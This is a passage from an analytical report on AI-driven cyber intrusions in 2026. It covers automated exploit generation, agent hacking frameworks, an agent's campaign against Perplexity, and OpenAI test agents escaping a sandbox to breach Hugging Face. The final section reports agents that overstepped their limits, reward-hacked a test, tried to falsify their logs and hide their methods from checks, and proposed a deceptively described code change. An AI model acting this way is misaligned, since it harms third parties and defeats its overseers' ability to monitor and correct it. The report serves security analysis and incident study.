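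On the day of the report, Google published a companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based security product as an answer to autonomous attacks. Promoting the product gave Google a reason to make the threat sound new, but that motive doesn't account for the tool or the stolen data.

### What "first fully automated" means

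Otto's article says Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, with no human involved at any stage. But the passage it quotes from Google describes only the first known use of such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with nobody directing the process. That covers how the attacker gained access, but not who decided to attack French media companies, who chose what to steal or who moved through the networks afterwards.

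Even in the narrower claim, "discovery" is a loose term. When exploit_agent examines a patch, somebody has already found, reported and fixed the flaw. The agents have to work out the flaw from the fix, which is much easier than what GTG-10007 was attempting. However, GTG-10007's operators stepped in once the automated work had produced an opening, while exploit_agent apparently continued without human operators.

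Companies had already announced several firsts involving AI in the previous 15 months:

| Announced | The claimed first | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, ESET | AI-powered ransomware | University researchers built it as a prototype |
| November 2025, Anthropic | Reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI | People approved the major steps |
| May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group | Zero-day exploit probably developed with AI, found with an attacker | No confirmed victims |
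| November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group | Finding and exploiting flaws with no human in the loop | Starts from other people's patches; success rate unknown |

These claims don't contradict each other, because each is about a different thing. They are also firsts only among the attacks Google has seen, and Google can't know what attackers did on servers that nobody found.

At least one earlier case may fit the November claim. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, ran a system whose agents looked for flaws in a target's web applications without human supervision. According to Anthropic, the attacker had also set the agents to exploit flaws in live systems. Anthropic had disrupted this activity by the end of August 2026. Google dates its observation to the most recent quarter, so GTG-50020 probably came first.

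GTG-50020's agents started from a target that a person gave them and tested it for common kinds of mistake, whereas exploit_agent started from a patch and could use the resulting exploit on any site that hadn't installed it. Google may well be right that exploit_agent had no known predecessor if the claim is about turning patches into attacks without a person. If the claim is about any automated search for flaws followed by an attack, GTG-50020 is a counterexample, and so, arguably, are OpenAI's test models, which broke into Hugging Face in July although nobody told them to.

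Earlier automated attacks relied on exploits that people had written. According to Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, this was true even of the networks of hijacked computers that began exploiting famous flaws such as Log4Shell as soon as the flaws made the news. exploit_agent differs in that models also write the exploit, which used to require an expert.

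That makes the exploitation autonomous by the definitions used here. There is little public evidence about what people did before and after the break-ins, so the operation as a whole may have been only semi-autonomous.

### The PHP patches of 21 October 2026

A few weeks before Google's announcement, many people had asked language models to do what exploit_agent was built to do automatically. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released a patch for the old memory flaws that Tzadik and colleagues had studied. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

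AI had a large part in finding the two vulnerabilities that PHP later listed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Calif found one critical flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz independently found both vulnerabilities. OpenAI then coordinated two months of repairs and preparation before anyone published the details. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far.

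Despite the secrecy, details and a demonstration exploit leaked on 20 October, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). CrowdSec, a security company that collects reports of blocked attacks, recorded the first attempted attack it saw more than three hours before the patch came out. Greig reports that Amazon later found attempts from as early as 17 October.

#### Hundreds of exploits that didn't work

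Within days, people had published hundreds of supposed exploits on GitHub. Taylor, a software developer writing roughly ten hours after the disclosure, put the number in the thousands. Most were probably AI-generated, and hardly any worked. Taylor challenged readers to set up an ordinary PHP server and run the programs without asking a model to do it.

Taylor found several cases in which the exploit seemed to work only because the test server had another serious flaw, which he blamed on the model. The user saw a successful attack and published the result. This kind of error is harder to catch than the false passwords Claude gave GTG-1002, because the test itself was wrong and a user who didn't understand the flaw couldn't tell.

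Other specialists reached the same conclusion. McIntyre told Greig that many of the exploits in use were "garbage and nonfunctional". CrowdSec cites the security company Sansec, which tested the public code and found that none of it worked on a default PHP installation. One common obstacle was address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory. An exploit fails if it looks for the data in the wrong place.

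The attacks CrowdSec recorded look like people trying out such code. Between 21 and 25 October, its sensors blocked 10,073 attempts from 1,187 internet addresses. Half the addresses sent a single request, although the known techniques need several requests to the same server. Only 24 addresses sent ten or more requests to one sensor. CrowdSec can count only the attempts its rules recognise, so a skilled attacker using a different method could be missing from these figures.

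#### Why experts succeeded with similar tools

Models could help produce working exploits for these flaws. Tzadik and colleagues demonstrated attacks on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three programs that run many websites, and say frontier models let them develop and adapt exploits in hours. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, it took two weeks to get from a bug that had stumped developers to working exploits. The two figures may cover different parts of the work, since adapting an exploit to a second program should be quicker than making the first one.

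The experts knew what a real success would look like and could correct a model that went wrong. They also had more time than someone who read about the flaws that morning. They may also have had better access to models, because safeguards may block an ordinary user's request for an exploit. The public record doesn't show how much each of these advantages mattered. VulnCheck's specialists also found a way past the memory protection, but McIntyre called that work "far from trivial".

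The shortage of exploits had therefore eased a great deal for experts and much less for everyone else, at least for a flaw this difficult. This may not be true of other flaws. Exploiting a logic flaw like the one Google reported in May requires no guesswork about a server's memory, and exploit_agent was built to study patches for web applications, where logic flaws are common. Its exploits could fail far less often than the PHP exploits on GitHub.

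#### False alarms, then a real one

The broken exploits still made work for defenders, who had to tell them apart from the dangerous ones. Even large security companies made mistakes. Sophos reported a successful attack, then withdrew the report, saying it had seen only a few failed attempts.

Unit 42 made a more striking mistake when it reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws to get into a European government agency and had reached password data and login secrets within two hours. It also thought that an AI agent had carried out the later steps. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) includes both the original account and the retraction. The agency had been running a vulnerable PHP application, but Unit 42 could not confirm that the attackers had got in through the new flaws. The intrusion may well have involved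 an agent, but it isn't evidence that anyone had turned the PHP patch into a working attack.

Part of the confusion came from the word "exploitation". Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, told Greig that some companies used it to mean targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others used it to mean any attempt, including attempts with code that could not work. Hutchins had seen evidence only of the second kind.

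Better evidence appeared on 24 October. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers used one of the PHP flaws to run commands on three decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity. The servers record what attackers do to them. Hutchins called it the best confirmation he had seen. But Karimi warned that the decoys were set up in a way that made the attack easier, so the result doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere. It's also unknown whether the attackers used a model.

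On 26 October, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. It did not name victims or describe its evidence. The Israeli security company Dream separately claimed that attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, including some with links to the US government. Still, Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported on 27 October that the feared mass attacks had apparently not happened.

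On 22 October, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were running affected versions, and only about one million had the fix. Someone had also built a scanner that could identify vulnerable servers remotely. Hutchins expected several groups to have lists of these servers ready in case a reliable exploit became available.

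## Intrusions run with ready-made agent frameworks, 2026

Klein thought the framework around Claude was the hardest part of the system that GTG-1002 used in 2025. In 2026, attackers could download a framework for free instead of building one, because security specialists had published agent frameworks for testing companies' defences. Attackers ran these against networks they had no permission to touch. It is often hard to tell how much of an attack the agents carried out.

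### What a framework adds to a model

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a company's systems so that the company can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Skilled testers are expensive, so a firm the size of Pellworth Haulage might pay for only a few days of testing a year. With an agent framework, Pellworth's own technician could run a basic test every month.

The framework runs the model's commands and supplies its tools. Cairn, an open-source framework, gives each agent an isolated workspace with a command line, a web browser and a version of Linux built for security testing, according to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026).

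Cairn also keeps records, because a long intrusion produces far more text than a model can usefully take in at once. It stores what the agents learn as "facts" and the jobs still to do as "intents". If one agent discovered that Pellworth's gateway was running an old version of its software, Cairn could store that as a fact and have a second agent check whether a known flaw was still open, without repeating the first agent's work.

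Several agents can work at the same time. In attacks that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed, one agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while five others did jobs such as mapping targets and breaking in. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, can also read the output of a failed attempt, change the settings and try again without waiting for a person.

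The software around a model, called a harness, can make up for a weaker model. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), other models then matched it when run with a cheap harness.

The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of a third framework, ARTEX, and found that most ran on Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards. Many attackers were therefore out of reach of the account bans that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on. The finding doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded.

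### One program for testers and attackers

A tester who has Pellworth's permission can run exactly the same commands against its gateway as a criminal, and the software cannot reliably check whether a user has that permission. CyberStrikeAI's download page included an instruction to use the tool only on systems that users owned or had authorisation to test, but this did not prevent people from using it on other systems.

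Testers have to give clients a list of weaknesses with evidence for each, and the features made for this are useful to attackers too. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security arm, examined an exposed server from which someone had run CyberStrikeAI in October 2026, with 44 agents sharing the work. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the server held a report on each of at least 19 organisations, all in the same format, and at least 16 of the organisations were in Japan. The agents had been checking which weaknesses were real, so the reports don't show that the attacker broke into all 19.

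By then the frameworks were spreading quickly. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advised companies on dealing with intrusions run this way. A month later CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools, affecting federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, connects the frameworks with breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a nonprofit that runs university entrance exams. This connection doesn't show whether the agents carried out most of each breach or only the first scan.

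According to CISA's guide, the frameworks change only the speed and number of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. TrendAI agreed, writing that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The lone operators' attacks also relied mostly on poor security.

Sources agree less about who benefits. The Italian agency thought the frameworks gave less experienced attackers a reach they could rarely achieve before. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were "still figuring out" how to run them. On Russian-language forums, some were asking for tutors or offering to work for free to learn. Experienced attackers don't have this problem. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) describes research by the security company CrowdStrike on a hacker who used open-source AI tools to breach three organisations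 in five days. The tools did better each time with the hacker's feedback.

Gray was watching for paid services that would run the frameworks for customers. Criminals already rent ransomware this way, and a similar service for agents would make attacks much easier for beginners.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the case on 8 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used it to scan others and collect their credentials. The traffic came from the first organisation's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate.

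This attacker put a framework together from an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents, and didn't need specialised hacking software. The agents had written playbooks for how to scan and what to collect. They managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and switched between internet addresses without an operator.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced the campaign and provided the evidence that AI was involved. Its description of the prompt, instructions and playbooks is specific enough to suggest that its investigators recovered them, which would be much better evidence than speed alone. But neither SiliconANGLE nor ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* names the chatbot, and the public can't check which decisions the agents made on their own.

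It is also unclear what the six hours cover. ITPro's opening sentence includes the break-in at the cloud customer and attributes it to AI agents, but the article later applies the figure only to planning, building and running the credential theft. SiliconANGLE also treats the break-in as an earlier step, and doesn't attribute it to AI. Since the attacker had prepared the playbooks in advance, some of the planning must have happened before the six hours began.

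Even so, six hours was fast. The Zerofot operation took seven weeks to collect about 3,000 working credentials, though the totals aren't directly comparable because Google's count may include many that no longer worked. An attacker who started at ten in the evening could have finished before Pellworth's technician arrived for work. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expected criminals to favour attacks "faster than we can respond to".

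The theft was semi-autonomous, since a person wrote or obtained the playbooks and set up the agents, which then did the scanning and collecting. Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, and it described exploit_agent only two months later.

### Seven minutes to an internet provider's customer records

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators could recover, the attacker was looking at subscribers' personal details. By 13 minutes, they had placed webshells on three more servers. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) is the main account.

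The attacker got in through a web application that the provider had written for itself. Such applications often need a password for the company's database. For example, if Pellworth's customers can track their parcels online, the website has to look up each parcel in the database, and its files may contain the password. Anyone who takes over the website can then read that password.

The attack on the provider went roughly as follows. The attacker read the application's settings, obtained access to the database and used the application's own code to query it. The records contained names, addresses, telephone numbers and identifiers for subscribers' equipment. Meanwhile, the attacker found an upload function in a related application and used it to put webshells on the three other servers.

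Some of the servers couldn't connect directly to the attacker's machine. Within minutes of those connections failing, the attacker found a server that could connect and routed the others' traffic through it. Defenders contained the intrusion after a few hours.

#### What connects the intrusion to AI

The provider's compromised servers were communicating with an internet address where Microsoft found a CyberStrikeAI control panel. This is good evidence that the attacker had the framework, but Microsoft cautioned that it "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI divided the work (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

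The caution matters because CyberStrikeAI also includes ordinary functions for controlling hacked servers. An attacker could use these by hand with the agents switched off, and the control panel would look the same from outside.

The attacker's behaviour provides some further evidence. After almost every failure, the attacker changed one detail, such as the account, the route or a tool's settings, and tried again. After one failed connection attempt, the next waited eight seconds for an answer instead of six. Data collection, the spread to other servers and the work on the connection problem also overlapped. Agents working in parallel would produce this pattern, but so could a small team of people with good scripts.

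ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft concluded AI had sped up the cycle of trial and error, but did not conclude that the attack was fully autonomous. Decipher goes further, saying that the operation set up its relay "autonomously", but Microsoft's published evidence does not rule out that a person decided to do this. The intrusion was at least AI-assisted and probably semi-autonomous.

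The timings start with the first recovered command, and Microsoft notes that they leave out any preparation. If the attacker had spent a week studying the application, they might have known where to find the database password before the seven minutes began. A skilled person with that knowledge could perhaps have run the query just as quickly, though doing so while also breaking into three other servers would have been harder.

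Microsoft found that the attackers in seven other intrusions labelled tasks and wrote commands in a similar style, and recovered from failures at a similar pace. The victims included a government organisation, a national rail operator, a retailer and a university. Microsoft could not tie the seven to one control panel or operator and has not confirmed that any involved CyberStrikeAI, so they are much weaker evidence than the first case.

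### The failed attack on Perplexity

In late October and early November 2026, an attacker spent about two weeks trying to steal credentials from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. The attacker wanted to use two of the newest frontier models at Perplexity's expense through Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets companies use models from several developers. This case has the most detailed evidence of agents at work, because the attacker left the agent framework's records on an open server.

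Between 24 and 28 October, the attacker opened a handful of accounts with disposable email addresses and looked around, sending few requests. On 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, averaging more than 60 per second and peaking above 200. Two 15-minute bursts the next day together added about 22,000 more.

#### What the defences stopped

The agent tried several ways to reach credentials or private data. The figures come from Markovic and from The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

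| What the agent tried | Scale | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing addresses that other programs use to connect to Perplexity | 28,000 guesses | Set off the alarm; gave no access to internal services |
| Making Perplexity's servers open internal addresses that hand out credentials | No total published | Perplexity checked each destination and refused |
| Guessing the names of secret files in cloud storage | 3,681 lookups over 14 hours | Opened no private file |
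| Obtaining administrators' rights or other customers' data | No total published | Permission checks denied every attempt |

These are ordinary defences. Perplexity's service opens web links for its users, so an attacker can submit a link that points to a machine inside the company's own network. Perplexity's servers checked each link's actual destination when they connected, and the agent found no way around that check. The agent could also guess any number of addresses, but permission checks, an even older defence, required rights that its accounts didn't have.

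Perplexity's limit on how many requests each account could make worked less well, because the agent responded by opening new accounts. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses, so no single account showed how large the attack was. But a wave of new accounts all testing the system is suspicious in itself. Perplexity's agent product flagged the activity on 2 November and passed it to the security team. The company sells that product, so it had a reason to emphasise its role.

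Like exploit_agent, the agent made far more noise than a careful spy would accept. The noise did this attacker little harm, because they could abandon an account and open another, but it gave Perplexity time to investigate while the attack was still going on.

#### What the attacker's server revealed

The attacker's server provided better evidence that AI was involved than the number of requests, which doesn't prove it, as with GTG-1002. The security team found the server because some of the probes against Perplexity were set up to contact it if they worked. More than 10,000 files on it were open to anyone, including scripts, logs and the workspaces of Cairn's agents.

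The workspaces show what the agents did after a person gave them a goal. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours, with up to 14 running at once. The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, then returned to 19 of them and used what they had learned to start something new. Microsoft had no comparable records from the internet provider, where it could see the commands but not who or what had chosen them.

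This attack was close to autonomous by the definitions used here. The Hacker News describes the agent as running almost entirely on its own. A person still chose the goal and set up the server, and may have opened the first accounts.

#### The two other companies

The same files described attacks on two other companies, which Perplexity did not name. At the first, the agent found a customer's access token in an old version of the company's code. Someone had deleted the token from the current version, but nobody had cancelled it. The agent reportedly used it to take control of the customer's workspace, then reached internal systems and obtained credentials for Amazon's cloud. At the second, it reportedly broke into a demonstration system and took stored passwords and cloud keys.

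These findings come from the agent's own logs, which Perplexity warned may overstate what happened, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026). Claude falsely reported break-ins to GTG-1002's operators, and Cairn's agents may have made the same kind of mistake. Perplexity notified both companies on 4 November, and neither had commented publicly by early December. Files taken from the companies would be better evidence than the agent's conclusions, and The Hacker News mentions "extracted assets" on the server.

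If the logs are accurate, the agent succeeded when it found a usable token that someone had left exposed, but basic security controls blocked its other attempts. It never gained access to the models it targeted, even with the credentials it apparently stole.

### Can anyone withdraw a framework?

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. On 26 November it discontinued the open-source version and removed it from GitHub. ThreatBook said it did this because attackers were increasingly using AI testing tools, and that a closed version with more features would be available only to businesses whose identity it had verified. The change turned a free product into a paid one, so the company also had a commercial motive.

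By then, people had copied the project more than 1,300 times on GitHub, and some independent copies remained available after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Most of the people who copied it were probably curious programmers or testers. But an attacker needs only one working copy, and nobody can recall those already on private computers.

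ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub soon after attackers began to misuse it, but in November the FBI was still warning that attackers were adopting it rapidly. The person who attacked the internet provider replaced the CyberStrikeAI control panel with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed Hounded. That attacker could evidently substitute one framework for the other, so withdrawing either would have made little difference. The criminal behind the six-hour theft had managed with an ordinary coding chatbot, which no security company could have withdrawn.

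The removal may still help in smaller ways. Without an official version, a newcomer has to choose among strangers' copies, which ThreatBook warned may not be safe. A criminal who installs one could give someone else access to the criminal's own computer. The copies will also become outdated unless somebody maintains them, and security companies will learn to recognise them. These obstacles should mostly affect the beginners on Gray's forums, who already struggle to get the software running. An experienced attacker can repair an old copy, perhaps with a model's help.

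Closing CyberStrikeAI's source also makes testing harder for defenders, while attackers who already have a copy can keep using it. Before the change, Pellworth's technician could have downloaded it and tested the company's gateway for little more than the price of running the model. Now Pellworth would have to buy the closed version, trust an unofficial copy or switch to another free framework.

Charging for a tool and checking its buyers doesn't reliably keep it from criminals either. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating intrusions, dates from 2012, and criminals and state-backed groups have widely used pirated copies (Martin, 2026, *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*). After its own security incident, Fortra, which makes the program, revoked every customer's licence and released a version that rejects the old ones. That may not stop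 pirated copies with the licence check disabled. ThreatBook can't cut off CyberStrikeAI's users this way, because the tool is open source and people who downloaded it don't need a licence key to run it.

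## OpenAI's test models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for openly released models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given them practice targets in an isolated environment to test how well they could hack. Every earlier attack in this report started with someone who wanted to get into other people's systems.

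Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI worked out that the models were its own a week after the attack ended. This is probably the best-documented intrusion by language models so far, because both companies have since published detailed accounts and three outside researchers have read the agents' records. California has since sued OpenAI.

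### The test and the two models

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret text, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were told to use only the intended flaw and that any other route would count as a failure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

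Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. In its technical report, published in August, OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without two protections that OpenAI's customers get: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The main remaining protection was the sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

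### Warnings from May to July

The agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, tried to get files they had no access to; left notes for one another; used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token | The report mentions no response at the time |
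| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission; created a repository on Hugging Face with exposed tokens | An internal team noticed some of the notes and internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws |

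OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again a day later.

The alert on 27 June looks like the clearest missed opportunity. The responders had already connected the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using the service to exchange messages. Yet OpenAI writes that a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not recognise the importance of these messages. The responders' findings evidently didn't reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off.

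OpenAI repaired what it found in early July and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. But it treated the problem mainly as a flaw in one service. The agents had also shown that they would look for another way out whenever a task seemed impossible, and blocking one route did not change that behavior.

### The attack, 8 to 13 July

On 8 July, agents left their test environment through flaws in shared infrastructure. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking others for help. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but within a few hours more than 50 of them were exchanging messages. One wrote in its reasoning (the working notes a model produces before it acts), "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

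The agents soon organised themselves. The one that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then assigned work to many other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Agents reserved pieces of shared equipment and announced plans so that others could veto them. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, they eventually began signing important messages cryptographically. These arrangements didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when it received none.

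On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read private files from one of Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated this and shared the method. Around midday UTC, hundreds of agents switched from other work to the attack.

At about four that afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

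At around 1:30 am on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Wijk's team suspects that an outside process ended the runs, but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents, now without most of their coordinators, carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists an improvement to the company's alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend delayed the response.

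### How far the agents got

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, its accounts with several cloud providers, its code storage and its staff messaging system.

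The agents accessed limited internal data, including parts of private datasets and archives. Some of this data concerned CyberGym, a hacking test similar to the one the agents were taking. They copied part of the private material into public repositories on Hugging Face, in one case after encrypting it. Anyone could have downloaded it from there, but neither company reports that this happened.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and confirmed that the software it publishes was clean. On 13 July, however, an agent modified one private code repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software, with a misleading, harmless-sounding description. The change never went into use, but this was one of the more dangerous steps in the attack because many companies download models and software from Hugging Face.

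Agents also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. Modal said its own platform remained secure, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took during the attack and found that most of them failed. A human intruder might have given up much earlier, but the agents lost little by failing, and hundreds of them were trying at once.

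### How the companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that it didn't know whether the system used a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasted the attack with earlier ones, in which AI had written code or phishing emails or automated single tasks.

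Hugging Face correctly inferred that AI was involved from thousands of rapid actions spread over many short-lived environments. But neither of its guesses fitted the actual case of a developer testing its own models. Traces of this kind can show that agents were at work without showing who ran them or whether anyone intended the attack.

Hugging Face had also used language models to detect and reconstruct the intrusion. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

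On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert notified OpenAI of more agents that had taken control of part of its own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on yet another internal model and had found keys and code left by earlier agents.

OpenAI investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

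The announcement came 13 days after the agents left their test environment on 8 July. OpenAI noticed them because they attacked OpenAI again, not because it had seen them attacking someone else. If they had stopped on 13 July and left no files behind, Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped training and running the research model on 25 July.

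### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, because a program can contain a real flaw that gives an attacker no way to get at the flag. The test's creators estimated that about 30 to 40% of all the tasks were impossible, which is more than the 22% that no model had answered correctly. If both figures are right, agents must have passed some "impossible" tasks by a route the test was not supposed to allow.

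An agent could have reported that a task was impossible, but the research model's training had made it unlikely to give up. The longer agents worked, the more often they probed their surroundings and ended up on the board. OpenAI later searched the records of earlier training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training progressed. In one case, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It broke into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received full credit, which reinforced the behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to measure.

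The message board let all the agents use each discovery. Without it, the agent that found the exposed credentials could have used them only for its own attempts. Some agents even risked their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. For example, some set up scripts to report back, after they had finished, on how the test scored them, though they would never see the results themselves.

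In explaining why the agents chose Hugging Face, OpenAI emphasises that they expected to find solutions to their tasks there. Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers, think the agents mainly wanted clues about how passing was judged. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answer for any task. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained their answers.

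The agents already had the flag but expected a check on how they had obtained it. They spent days trying to fake or hide the steps they had taken, and searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how the check worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

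The researchers' explanation is better supported because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they had the answers. But the two motives overlap. The agents' first requests on the board were for public material related to their tasks, and OpenAI's simpler explanation may be enough to explain those early searches.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. Most of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat, however, and only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched that week ever used the board.

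### Comparing the three accounts

| Account | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recorded actions | No view of the agents' reasoning or instructions |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, and training and test records since May | A company judging its own conduct |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the message board | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied |

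The accounts agree on the main events. Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 July and OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, probably because they counted different things. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's statement that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, which would put their entry in the early hours of 11 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on a machine the agents had used as a base, so the earliest entries may be preparations for the break-in.

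In July OpenAI called the research model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that OpenAI planned to release it. By August OpenAI was describing it as a prototype it had never intended to release. The July statement was preliminary and may have been wrong, but the later description also suits OpenAI better.

A more important disagreement is about whether the agents managed to falsify their own records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had made the record show something other than what they had run. All of these were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's monitors may read a different log, but the researchers believed that they had the real transcripts. They add that they could have missed a more skilful forgery.

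OpenAI also writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. The agents did get into Hugging Face, but their aim was to fool the scoring they imagined, and the researchers found that they had not worked out a general way to do that by 13 July.

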